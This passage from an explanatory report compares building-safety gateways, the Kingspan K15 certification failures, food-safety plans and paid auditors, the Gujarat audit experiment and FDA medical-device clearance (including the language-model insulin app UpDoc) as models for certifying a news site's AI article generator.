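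The regulator has six weeks to decide on a major change. A client can combine related changes in one application, but if a further change follows from one already under review, the client must wait for the first decision before notifying the regulator of the further change or applying for it. This prevents the regulator from approving, for example, a staircase that depends on a wall it is about to reject, but a series of dependent changes can take months.

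Emergency repairs to an existing tower are an exception. If there is no time to apply, the client may start work, tell the regulator as soon as reasonably practicable and apply for a certificate afterwards. A similar exception for AI tools would answer ICLE's objection about delayed repairs.

### Waiting for approval

The Building Safety Regulator has missed its deadlines by a wide margin. The legal limit is 12 weeks for an application to build a new higher-risk building and eight for work on an existing one. In August 2025 the median approval for a new building took 43 weeks, and the regulator approved only 39% of applications (Housing Today, 2026). On 1 October 2025 it was working on 152 applications for new buildings, covering 33,670 homes (Building Safety Regulator, *Building Control Approval application data*, 2025).

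Waits for new buildings have roughly halved since then. The table gives medians from FIS (2026), a trade body for the interiors sector, and from the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026).

| Application | Legal limit | Median, May to July 2026 | Median, 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New building or conversion | 12 weeks | 22 weeks | 20 weeks |
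| External repairs, such as replacing cladding | 8 weeks | 34 weeks | 32 weeks |
| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 32 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Completion certificate | 8 weeks | – | 21 weeks |

The regulator and the applicant can agree in writing to a longer period, so a 20-week wait does not always break the law. But when the median wait is well above the limit in every category, the limit does little to help a developer predict when work can start.

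The largest change was in how the Building Safety Regulator organised its assessments. It had assembled a separate team of specialists for each application, and a backlog had built up. In August 2025 it gave new-build applications to an Innovation Unit instead. It also sent applications in batches to outside suppliers. Glover reported in *Building Safety Regulator reports strong Gateway 2 approval numbers* that by spring 2026 these suppliers were returning full assessments in a median of four weeks. The regulator also used conditional approval more often, and in November 2025 it said that many of its recent approvals had come with requirements attached.

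The approval rate for new buildings reached 95% in the latest period. Developers may be submitting better applications, and the regulator says well-prepared ones go through about 50% faster. Conditional approval probably explains some of the rise too, since it postpones part of the scrutiny until after work has begun, but the published figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

Approval rates also leave out applications that never reach a decision. Between May and July 2026 the regulator decided 340 applications across all categories and approved 82% of them, but by FIS's count another 300 were invalid or withdrawn. Only about 44% of the 640 ended in approval. Most of the 300 were for internal refurbishment, and incomplete paperwork is a common reason for invalidity, according to the roofing trade body NFRC (2026).

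The delays to external repairs are the hardest to defend. NFRC reported in May 2026 that the median wait had risen from 36 to 46 weeks. The regulator began an improvement plan in April and partly blames old, complicated cases for the remaining delays. Many of these projects replace dangerous cladding on occupied blocks, so slow checks expose residents for longer to a fire hazard that the regime is meant to reduce.

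By November 2026, three years after the rules took effect, no new building that passed gateway 2 had reached gateway 3. So there is almost no evidence about whether the full sequence produces safer towers, though there is plenty about how long gateway 2 approval takes.

### Kingspan K15

Building inspectors check how a wall is put together, but they usually rely on test reports and product certificates to judge how its insulation behaves in a fire. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) describes what was wrong with that evidence for Kooltherm K15, a foam insulation board made by the Irish company Kingspan.

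Kingspan's K15 insulation was not a main cause of the Grenfell fire. It made up around 5% of the tower's insulation, according to Shares Magazine's *Kingspan claims vindication with latest Grenfell inquiry report*. The Inquiry examined K15 because Kingspan's marketing of it had created a market that encouraged Celotex, a competitor that made most of the tower's insulation, to mislead buyers too.

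K15 is a combustible insulation. Under the official guidance of the time, builders could use combustible insulation above 18 metres only as part of a complete wall design that had passed BS 8414, a large fire test. A pass applied only to the design tested, so no test could show that K15 was acceptable for tall buildings in general.

On 31 May 2005 a wall containing K15 passed a test by the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a testing organisation. The wall's outer layer was a non-combustible cement-based board that no builder would install. Kingspan had hoped that BRE would then write a report supporting the use of K15 behind any non-combustible cladding, but BRE never did. A Kingspan employee told managers in January 2008 that "BRE are adamant that approval only applies to what is tested". Kingspan nevertheless told customers that K15 itself had passed.

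In 2006 Kingspan changed the product's foam chemistry and manufacturing process, and perforated the foil on its surface. The holes took up less than 0.5% of the board's area, and Kingspan's technical director did not expect the new board to behave very differently in a fire. But the foil's manufacturer had warned Kingspan in July 2005 that it would, because gases from the heated foam could escape through the holes and burn. Kingspan sold the new board under the old name and did not tell the market about the change.

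Kingspan's internal procedure for product changes included fire testing. A manager signed off the fire testing in February 2008, more than a year after the new board went on sale. Staff told the Inquiry that signing off meant only that the work was being dealt with.

In December 2007 the new K15 failed a fire test at BRE. It "burnt very ferociously", according to evidence in The Irish News' *Kingspan insulation product used on Grenfell Tower failed 2007 fire test* (2020). It failed another test in 2008, but Kingspan kept selling it and citing the 2005 result. Kingspan later used a July 2014 test in the same way, although the board tested was a development version it did not make commercially. No wall containing the K15 on sale had an official classification based on the large fire test until June 2015, almost nine years after the change.

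Kingspan also used BRE's report on one failed fire test to obtain 29 desktop assessments, which are written opinions about walls that have not been fire-tested. Inside Housing's *Kingspan used BRE report on failed test* reported that none of the 29 mentioned the failure, even though BRE had written three of them.

Kingspan withdrew the 2005 report in October 2020, during the Inquiry. It explained that the test "was not representative of the K15 product" sold since 2006, according to Inside Housing's *Kingspan withdraws insulation fire test*.

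### The certifiers

Two outside bodies could have caught the change. One was the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier, which issued a certificate for K15 in 2008. Kingspan had concealed from the BBA that the board on sale differed from the one tested in 2005, according to Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report*.

Kingspan then applied to Local Authority Building Control (LABC), the membership body for council building inspectors, which ran a product approval scheme. An LABC certificate was meant to save councils from each having to check the same product. Herefordshire council took on the assessment because it was close to Kingspan's site. Its surveyor had no training in how materials react to fire, and the county had no building over 18 metres. The surveyor raised these doubts with LABC and, in an account the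 Grenfell Tower Inquiry accepted, was told there was little to do beyond checking the BBA certificate. The LABC director who carried out the second check said he would probably not have looked beyond the certificate either.

LABC's certificate, issued in May 2009, falsely described K15 as a material that "can be considered" of limited combustibility and suitable for buildings over 18 metres. The BBA had relied on Kingspan, LABC had relied on the BBA, and councils across England and Wales were supposed to rely on LABC. Each new certificate made the product look better checked, though nobody had gone back to check what had burned in 2005. Accreditation made this worse because it was part of the reason LABC trusted the BBA.

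The Inquiry blamed "deeply entrenched and persistent dishonesty" at Kingspan, and found that serious incompetence at the BBA and LABC had made it easier. Both bodies had negotiated the wording of their certificates with Kingspan. Commercial certifiers have a reason to keep manufacturers happy, as do food auditors paid by the firms they audit. But LABC belonged to public authorities and its scheme was also supposed to bring in business, so taking inspection away from private firms would not by itself have removed the commercial pressure. The Herefordshire surveyor believed he had been given the job because he handled marketing for his department.

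In its submission to the Inquiry, Kingspan (2020) admitted shortcomings in how it had run and used three tests, but argued that later tests had supported its claims. Even if they did, customers were buying the board between 2006 and 2015 when nobody had properly established how it would perform in the wall of a tall building. In 2024 the company again acknowledged "wholly unacceptable historical failings" in its British insulation business.

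Other manufacturers behaved similarly. Arconic made the cladding panels that were the main reason the Grenfell fire spread so fast. In 2006 an Arconic sales representative warned colleagues that the company had given customers certificates that did not apply to the products it was selling. Celotex changed an ingredient in some of its insulation in 2012 without telling the BBA, which had expressly asked to be told about such changes.

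The gateways might not catch another case like K15, because their change rules apply to the people responsible for a building project. If a manufacturer alters a board but keeps its name and claimed fire classification, the contractor has no change to record.

### Applying this to an AI tool

Staged checks would transfer fairly well to generative AI. For the local news site's article generator, an inspector could sample the training data before training, test the model before anyone builds on it, and test the complete tool before it publishes. The data check is most like inspecting a trench before it is covered, because nobody can reliably recover the full list of training documents from a finished model.

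However, an inspector would learn less from looking at an AI model than at a building. A photograph of steel bars before the concrete is poured is useful because engineers know how much load such bars can hold. An exact copy of a model's weights is easy to keep, but an inspector cannot tell from it whether the model will mistake the victim in a police log for the suspect, so the inspector still has to test the model on old logs.

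Sorting changes by how much oversight they need would also work for AI tools. The news site might log a new source of match results in the same format, notify the inspector of a new content filter that performs at least as well as the old one, and wait for approval before changing the model or publishing crime stories that no editor has read. The English rule for product swaps is a good pattern because it sorts them by fire classification, not by how big the change looks. The holes in K15's foil looked trivial, and an extra sentence in a generator's instructions may look trivial too. But such a rule depends on a trustworthy measure, and many tests of language models are still too weak to serve as one.

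Speed is a bigger obstacle. If each major change took the full six weeks and depended on the one before, the site could make about eight a year. One way to avoid this delay is to approve some changes in advance, as American medical device law allows for medical software.

Construction also ends, and the completion certificate describes the building as it is on that day. An article generator can keep changing, since its owner may rewrite the instructions next week and its model may change as well. If the site reaches the model over the internet, the developer can replace it with a new version under the same name, just as a contractor who ordered K15 in 2006 could receive a changed product under the same name. A certificate for the generator would have to name the exact version of the model, and the developer would have to tell the site and the certifier whenever that version changed.

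## Food safety plans and paid auditors

A tower gets one completion certificate, but a food factory makes new products every day, much as an article generator does. Suppose a plant fills 100,000 jars of peanut butter in a day and 100 of them contain salmonella. If the plant tests 60 jars at random, there is a 94% chance that all 60 will be clean. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad jar, it would have to open and test about 3,000, and it couldn't sell any of those afterwards.

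Food regulators therefore concentrate on the process. If every peanut goes through a roaster hot enough to kill salmonella, and nothing contaminates the peanuts afterwards, the jars should be safe even if nobody tests them. Regulators and companies still test samples of the product, mainly to check that the process is working.

Food safety plans usually follow a method called hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. The company writes and runs its own plan, and inspectors or auditors check it. According to Penn State Extension, the National Academy of Sciences recommended in 1985 that American food regulations adopt HACCP. International guidelines followed in 2003, and soon afterwards the European Union, Canada, Australia and Japan began requiring food businesses to have plans.

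### The seven principles

An American advisory committee on food microbiology set out the principles in NACMCF's *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997). In a dairy they would work roughly like this:

1. Analyse the hazards. The dairy lists whatever could make its milk dangerous, such as listeria from the farm.
2. Choose the critical control points. HHS, the American health department, defines these as points where a loss of control may create an unacceptable health risk. The pasteuriser is one because it kills the bacteria, but the machine that stacks the crates is not.
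3. Set a critical limit for each point, such as at least 72°C for at least 15 seconds.
4. Monitor the limit. A thermometer records the temperature continuously.
5. Decide in advance on a corrective action. If the temperature drops, a valve sends the milk back for reheating.
6. Verify that the system works. Staff check the thermometer against a more accurate one and test some of the finished milk.
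7. Keep records, including the temperature charts and what staff did about each drop.

An inspector who visits once a year can use the records to check the days in between. A dairy's temperature chart for a Tuesday in March shows whether that day's milk got hot enough, even though customers drank it long ago. This works because scientists already know what 72°C does to listeria, but it also requires the dairy to have recorded the temperatures honestly.

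Some foods are produced without a step that kills all pathogens. People usually eat lettuce raw, and washing removes only some of the contamination. In summer 2026 an outbreak of the parasite Cyclospora, associated with iceberg lettuce from the producer Taylor Farms, made almost 13,000 people ill, put 560 in hospital and killed two. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food apart from meat, responded with a ten-point plan (Beach, 2026, *FDA announces plan to address Cyclospora on fresh produce*).

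### A plan for the article generator

No known step removes every false statement from an article generator's draft, just as no step makes raw lettuce as safe as pasteurization makes milk. The generator's owner can still write a safety plan, like this one for a single hazard at our local news site.

| Part of the plan | What the news site does |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An article makes a false claim about a named person |
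| Critical control point | The step between the finished draft and publication |
| Critical limit | Zero claims about a named person without a match in the source record |
| Monitoring | Software finds each named person in the draft, notes what the draft says they did, and compares this with the police log |
| Corrective action | The site holds the article until an editor has corrected it against the log or deleted it |
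| Verification | Every week an editor compares 50 published articles with their logs, and every month the site runs invented logs in which the victim and suspect are easy to confuse |
| Records | The log, the draft, the result of the comparison and the editor's decision |

On the morning of the fraud story, the software would have found the shopkeeper listed in the log as the person who made the report. The draft said police had charged the shopkeeper, so the site would have held the article.

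Suppose the site would publish a false claim about someone every other day without the software. If the software catches 95% of these claims, the site publishes one every 40 days. The improvement may be smaller if the software is also a language model, because both models may misread the same oddly worded log.

The limit is also less exact than 72°C, because someone has to decide what counts as a match. "Police questioned the shopkeeper" may be true and still mislead readers. And if the police log is wrong, an article that repeats the error will still pass the check.

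But this check has two advantages over a test before release. It doesn't use up the product, so the site can check every article instead of a sample. It also keeps working when the site changes its model, although the software may be worse at catching the new model's mistakes. Under NACMCF's guidelines, a company should validate its plan again after a significant change in the product or process. For the news site, that could mean running the invented logs again before switching models.

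An outside auditor could check the plan, read the records and run some logs of its own. Food companies have bought audits like this for years, and some have failed badly.

### Peanut Corporation of America

Peanut Corporation of America supplied peanut products to other food companies from plants including those in Blakely, Georgia, and Plainview, Texas. In 2008 a private auditor, AIB International, rated both plants "superior", Supermarket News reported. The first salmonella illnesses were reported that September. By March 2009 the outbreak had sickened nearly 700 people and officials blamed it for at least nine deaths, according to 6abc. Salmonella had also turned up at the Texas plant.

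The peanut company paid for the audits. Its customer Kellogg relied on those from 2007 and 2008, which both rated the Georgia plant "superior". A Kellogg spokeswoman told reporters that the audits were supposed to assess whether the plant followed federal manufacturing rules. Such audits should also cover a supplier's laboratory results, but Kellogg was still trying to find out whether the auditor had looked at the plant's results or at state inspection reports, according to Perishable Pundit. The laboratory results mattered because the company had shipped products after its own tests found salmonella.

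Nestlé's own inspectors found the Georgia plant filthy in 2002 and serious pest problems in Texas in 2006, and Nestlé decided not to buy. But as Restaurant Business noted, the law did not require private inspectors to tell the government what they found, so other customers kept buying. In this case, a buyer that would have had to put the peanuts in its own products did a better inspection than an outside auditor paid by the seller. A large publisher that tests a generator before buying it may likewise look harder than a certifier would, though a small news site can't afford such testing.

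*Private inspections of food companies seen as weak* (Alonso-Zaldivar, 2009) described documents from a House of Representatives hearing that showed how the private inspectors had missed long-standing sanitary problems. AIB said in its defence that state inspectors had missed them too. Georgia's agriculture department inspected the plant in October 2008, a month after the first reports of illness, and recorded only minor violations, according to Food Engineering. AIB also objected to how others had used a chummy message in which its auditor called the plant manager a "lucky guy". It said the message was about an audit planned for 2009, which never took place. That correction is fair, but it doesn't explain the "superior" ratings.

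### Jensen Farms

On 25 July 2011 an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, a score of 96 out of 100 and another "superior" rating. The first illness came to light within days, according to *The Deadly 2011 Cantaloupe Listeria Outbreak*, an account of the case by the lawyer Marler. Meat+Poultry reported in January 2012 that listeria from the melons had infected 146 people in 28 states, of whom 30 had died and one had miscarried.

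The farm had hired the audit firm Primus Labs, which subcontracted the job to Bio Food Safety. After the outbreak, the FDA found listeria on the packing equipment and on melons. It also found hard-to-clean equipment, dirty water pooling around the machinery, and no disinfectant in the wash water.

The auditor had noticed several deficiencies, but Bio Food Safety said its audits deducted points only for breaches of FDA regulations. According to Just Food, a farm lost no points for ignoring FDA guidance, which is not legally binding. The farm could therefore wash melons without disinfectant and still score 96. The score did not measure how safe the melons were, but supermarkets and other buyers relied on such scores to decide what to stock.

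Associated Press' *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012) reports that an audit company representative told congressional investigators that audits were not meant to help clients improve their food safety standards. But a cantaloupe farm bought a piece of used equipment partly on its auditor's recommendation, and the FDA later named that equipment as a probable factor in a Listeria outbreak, according to CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012). An FDA official called the arrangement "an inherent conflict of interest", WRVO (2012) reported. An auditor is unlikely to mark down equipment it recommended.

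After the listeria outbreak, Jensen Farms, its distributor, the audit firm and the subcontractor each blamed the others, according to Food Safety News' *Congressional Probe Finds Many to Blame for Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak*. Responsibility for a certified AI tool's errors could be similarly unclear, because the model developer, tool maker, news site and certifier might each have checked only part of it. The Alliance for Audited Media's code includes no test of accuracy, a gap much like the one at Jensen Farms.

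These two notorious cases, out of a very large number of audits, can't show how often a high score is wrong, or whether the auditors were careless, badly instructed or afraid of losing a client. To separate those explanations, someone would have to change how auditors get their work and pay, then compare their reports with the truth.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme in the Indian state of Gujarat has required the more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists worked with the state regulator to test a different way of running the scheme, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

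The old scheme already had safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about $480 per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800 to carry out. At that price, many auditors were probably inventing at least some of their readings.

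The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
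- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could check how accurate those auditors' reports were. The auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for dust and soot from boilers, but only 41% of the engineers' readings were within it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers', and a plant that passes narrowly attracts less suspicion than one with a perfect score.

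Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant had complied. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Honest audits put these plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, the regulator had utilities cut off at about a tenth of the plants. Honest reports would probably have had less effect if the regulator had rarely punished anyone.

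The study can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated plants got them as a package. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They also think the changes depend on each other. For instance, random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work, and a higher fee without repeat readings leaves room for bribes. The money in the central fund was raised for the study, so the experiment also doesn't show how plants would have reacted to a levy.

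The authors warn that their results may not carry over to other industries, but the incentive they changed exists wherever the audited company picks and pays its auditor. Strict auditors lose clients to lenient ones, whether the product is melons or software. The first questions to ask about California's independence rules for AI auditors are therefore who chooses the auditor and who sets the fee.

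Repeat checks would be harder to interpret for a generative AI tool. Suppose one draft in 100 contains a serious error, and two honest auditors each check 300 drafts. Each should expect to find about three errors, but one might easily find one and the other six. A regulator who paid auditors for accuracy based on these counts would mostly be rewarding luck, so it would need much larger samples or an average over many tools. However, a second auditor can test an exact copy of the model with the same settings, whereas engineers rechecking a factory can't measure the same smoke again.

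### Grades in restaurant windows

Regulators can also publish inspection results so that customers can avoid businesses that score badly. Los Angeles County did this in January 1998, when it introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen, customers had responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California.

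That last figure was very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited it in 61% of the adoption debates they identified. The researchers had planned to measure hospital admissions in a trial of grades in Seattle, but the numbers varied too much to detect even a 20% fall. This made them wonder how the Los Angeles study had detected one.

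The original study used data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California and peaked around 1994. Its main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch. Illness was already falling across the region before any restaurant in Los Angeles put up a grade, and it kept falling during the original study period.

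Neighboring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, yet its salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading policy in those years, and found an "effect" of about the same size. Egg producers had meanwhile introduced salmonella testing, vaccination and HACCP plans, which probably explain a good part of the fall. If so, researchers had credited restaurant grades with an improvement that came more from process controls on farms.

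Jin and Leslie defended their result in a reply, also called *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They still found a decline relative to the rest of California, but conceded that it was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019) that such spillovers would also undermine the original comparison, and that adding just two earlier years of data removed the effect. Their case is stronger, because it is hard to believe that grades in Los Angeles cut illness more in Orange County than in Los Angeles itself, particularly when contaminated eggs explain the same pattern.

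Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, and there is other evidence that people react to published results. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when Yelp, a review site, posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12% for restaurants with low scores relative to the others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received a warning were less likely to get a second.

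However, customers can react to a grade even when it is inaccurate. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections and found serious faults in the grading systems of San Diego and New York. In New York, a restaurant's grade depended heavily on which inspector came. An AI tool's published grade would probably affect sales too, so an unreliable test would do more harm by leading buyers to leave good tools for worse ones.

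### Certifiers of imported food

The FDA has too many foreign factories to visit regularly. *A response to Bill Marler's Project 2027* (2026), an opinion piece in Food Safety News, argues that the agency "cannot inspect its way to a safe global food supply". One alternative is to supervise private certifiers. A 2011 food safety law required the FDA to set up such a system, and the agency completed the rules in 2015.

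The FDA recognises accreditation bodies, these bodies accredit certifiers, and the certifiers audit foreign food facilities. According to the FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Accredited Third-Party Certification*, certifiers must make unannounced visits and must tell the FDA if they find a condition that could seriously endanger public health. Under the rule, only a regulatory audit can lead to a certificate, while a consultative audit is for the facility's own use.

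These rules address several of the problems at the peanut plants and the melon farm. But the programme covers only foreign facilities, and both companies were American. It is also voluntary. Importers who use it usually do so because food from certified facilities may qualify for faster entry to the country.

The FDA's supervision looks thin. It recognised its first accreditation body only in January 2018. A fee notice in the Federal Register (2025) assumes that the agency will monitor 10% of accreditation bodies on site. For each accreditation body or certifier the FDA evaluates, the notice allows 22 hours for reading records, eight on site and eight for writing the report. It includes no time for repeating a sample of audits, which was an essential part of the Gujarat reform. An established certifier pays a modest $3,122 a year, but an accreditation body pays $53,440 to apply. The FDA can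 also accredit certifiers directly in some circumstances, but by July 2025 it had never done so.

The law also lets the FDA require certification for particular foods. The agency first used this power on 31 October 2025, more than 14 years after Congress granted it, as Mondaq noted. The FDA had found radioactive caesium-137 in Indonesian products, and now requires certificates for all shrimp and spices from Java and one province of Sumatra.

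Companies on the FDA's stricter "red list" must first have an accredited third party certify that their caesium controls work, according to FDA (2025). They can then move to the "yellow list", where each shipment needs its own certificate from the Indonesian government.

A regulator could treat generative AI the same way, leaving most tools alone and demanding certificates only for a type of tool that had already shown a dangerous fault. This would avoid testing thousands of harmless products, but the regulator would act only after somebody had found the problem. The requirement would also be harder to enforce for AI than for food. Customs officers can turn back a container of shrimp that has no certificate, but a news site's articles don't pass through a port, so an official would have to order the site to stop publishing them.

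## Medical device approval and its first language-model products

The FDA reviews many medical devices, including software, before they can be sold, though it lets most food go on sale without prior review. How much evidence it requires depends on what the maker says the device is for and how badly a faulty one could hurt a patient. Language models are hard to fit into this system because people can ask them about almost anything.

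American law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Bandages are in Class I, infusion pumps in Class II and pacemakers in Class III. Makers of devices in every class must register with the FDA, report injuries and follow rules on design and manufacturing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most Class I devices need no review before sale.

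A Class II device usually needs 510(k) clearance, for which the maker has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. If a low- or moderate-risk device is too new to have a predicate, the maker can file a De Novo request. If the request is granted, the device can serve as a predicate for later ones. IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, went through De Novo in 2018. Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), the strictest route, for which the maker has to supply clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. American device law uses the term "premarket approval" only for this route.

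FDA staff do most of the reviewing, and the maker pays for the tests and usually a fee. Selling a device without the clearance it needs is illegal, so the FDA can stop a release by withholding clearance.

### Clearance by resemblance

Nearly all AI devices have come through the 510(k) route. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices, which goes back to 1995 but is not comprehensive, according to the agency, had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, counted 1,553 cleared by 510(k), or 96.2%, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. A study of devices authorised through 2025 found the same share, 1,376 of 1,430, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

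Critics usually object that resemblance is weak evidence of benefit. If the predicate's manufacturer never had to show that it helped patients, the new device's manufacturer may not have to either, and the predicate may itself have been cleared because it resembled a still older device. The K15 insulation certificates had a similar weakness because each certifier relied on the one before, although FDA reviewers do look at test results for each new device.

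Studies of the public record give the criticism some support. A study of 903 AI devices found that almost a quarter of the submissions reported having no clinical performance study, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists. IntuitionLabs describes a separate review of 691 devices, which found that a randomised trial was cited for 1.6% of them and effects on patients' health were reported for under 1%. Makers had recalled 5.8% of the devices.

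These figures look worse than they are for some products. The maker of a program that measures tumours on scans can compare the program's measurements with radiologists' on stored images, so a randomised trial might add little. A recall can also be for a minor fault. But the lack of trials matters a good deal for software that changes a patient's treatment, because an accurate measurement doesn't guarantee better health.

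### UpDoc

On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced clearance for what it called the first medical software to use "patient-facing large language models".

The app leaves little for a language model to decide. A clinician enters a treatment plan in a web portal, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, insulin taken and symptoms by typing or talking to the app. The software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rule. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the app uses a locked algorithm for dosing and a language model for conversation.

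The company's summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, describes further limits. A single adjustment can change the dose by at most 20% unless the clinician sets a different limit. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the app follows the plan. For any other symptom, it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The conversation can still cause harm. Suppose a patient on 20 units of insulin says "one-eighteen" and the model records 180. In mg/dL, the American unit, 118 is inside a typical target range of 80 to 130, and 180 is far above it. The dosing software could then work correctly and still recommend extra insulin that the patient doesn't need. The default limit would hold the first mistaken increase to 4 units, but a second could follow within days if the model repeated the error. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain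 FDA clearance, also argues in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the main risk is that the model will extract the wrong facts.

UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin calculator with a keypad. Legally, both belong to a category called "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which was presumably not written for conversational software. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes usability tests and software checks but no clinical studies. Innolitics traces UpDoc's origins to an earlier Stanford randomised trial of a voice-based system for adjusting insulin, but the company did no clinical testing for the clearance. The FDA decided in 85 days.

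The comparison with d-Nav is reasonable for the dose calculation, since both products apply a clinician's instructions to glucose readings. It is much weaker for the conversation, because a keypad gives no evidence of how often a language model records a spoken number incorrectly. The FDA may have seen such evidence in the company's software tests, but the public summary gives no error rate and does not identify the language model, its version or its instructions. A hospital could not learn from these documents whether UpDoc had since changed its model.

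Officials apparently don't count UpDoc as generative AI. A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but no generative one. Officials may reserve the term for devices whose generated output performs the medical function. It is also possible that the June announcement concerned a newer version, as Innolitics noted at the time, though McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* connects it to the December clearance. The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* encourages companies to include information in their public summaries that would help the agency identify language-model functions, so the list can't yet settle the question.

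Our local news site could copy UpDoc's design. Ordinary code would take each person's name and role from the police log and put them into fixed sentences, and the language model would write only the surrounding text. The shopkeeper would then appear as the person who reported the fraud. An inspector could check the code thoroughly, but would still have to test whether the model's text sometimes contradicted the fixed sentences.

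### Approving changes in advance

The FDA designed its device rules for products that stay largely the same after sale. If a company makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. This suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to update every month. In 2022 Congress therefore gave legal force to the predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes future changes and the tests they must pass. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) applies the idea to AI devices.

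The process works like this:

1. The company lists the changes it expects to make. For each, it describes how it will test the new version and what result counts as a pass.
2. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and can authorise both together.
3. When the company wants to make one of the changes, it runs the agreed tests.
4. If the new version passes, the company releases it without a new application, tells users what has changed and keeps records for later inspection.
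5. If the change goes beyond the plan, the company works out whether it is important enough to need a new application.

UpDoc's plan covers default settings, new insulin products, extra dosing features, the app's appearance, and new ways to enter data. It allows the company to connect another brand of glucose monitor if imported readings exactly match readings entered by hand, with no errors in converting units, and every automated test passes. For example, a reading of 10 mmol/L (the unit common in Europe) would have to be imported as 180 mg/dL.

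The plan does not cover letting the language model choose the dose, because all changes must preserve the fixed dosing logic. Nor does it cover offering the app to people with type 1 diabetes, whom the clearance excludes. If UpDoc made either change without new clearance, the product would legally be adulterated and misbranded.

The public description of the plan doesn't include replacing the language model. UpDoc would probably have to judge for itself whether a new model could significantly affect safety, which might be hard to know before testing it. A plan could cover such a replacement, but requiring the software to pass every test suits fixed software better than a model that may give different answers to the same question. For the model, the company and the FDA would have to agree on a tolerable error rate and a test large enough to measure it.

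Advance approval would still be one of the more useful things for an AI certifier to borrow, because it avoids the wait that the English building rules impose on each major change. With a change plan, the news site could add another council's minutes as soon as the generator passed a test on old minutes from that council, but a move into crime reporting would need a new review. The plan could also approve repairs for known kinds of fault in advance. Change plans are still unusual in medicine, where 10.2% of new AI clearances had one by 2025, according to IntuitionLabs.

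### The August 2026 discussion paper

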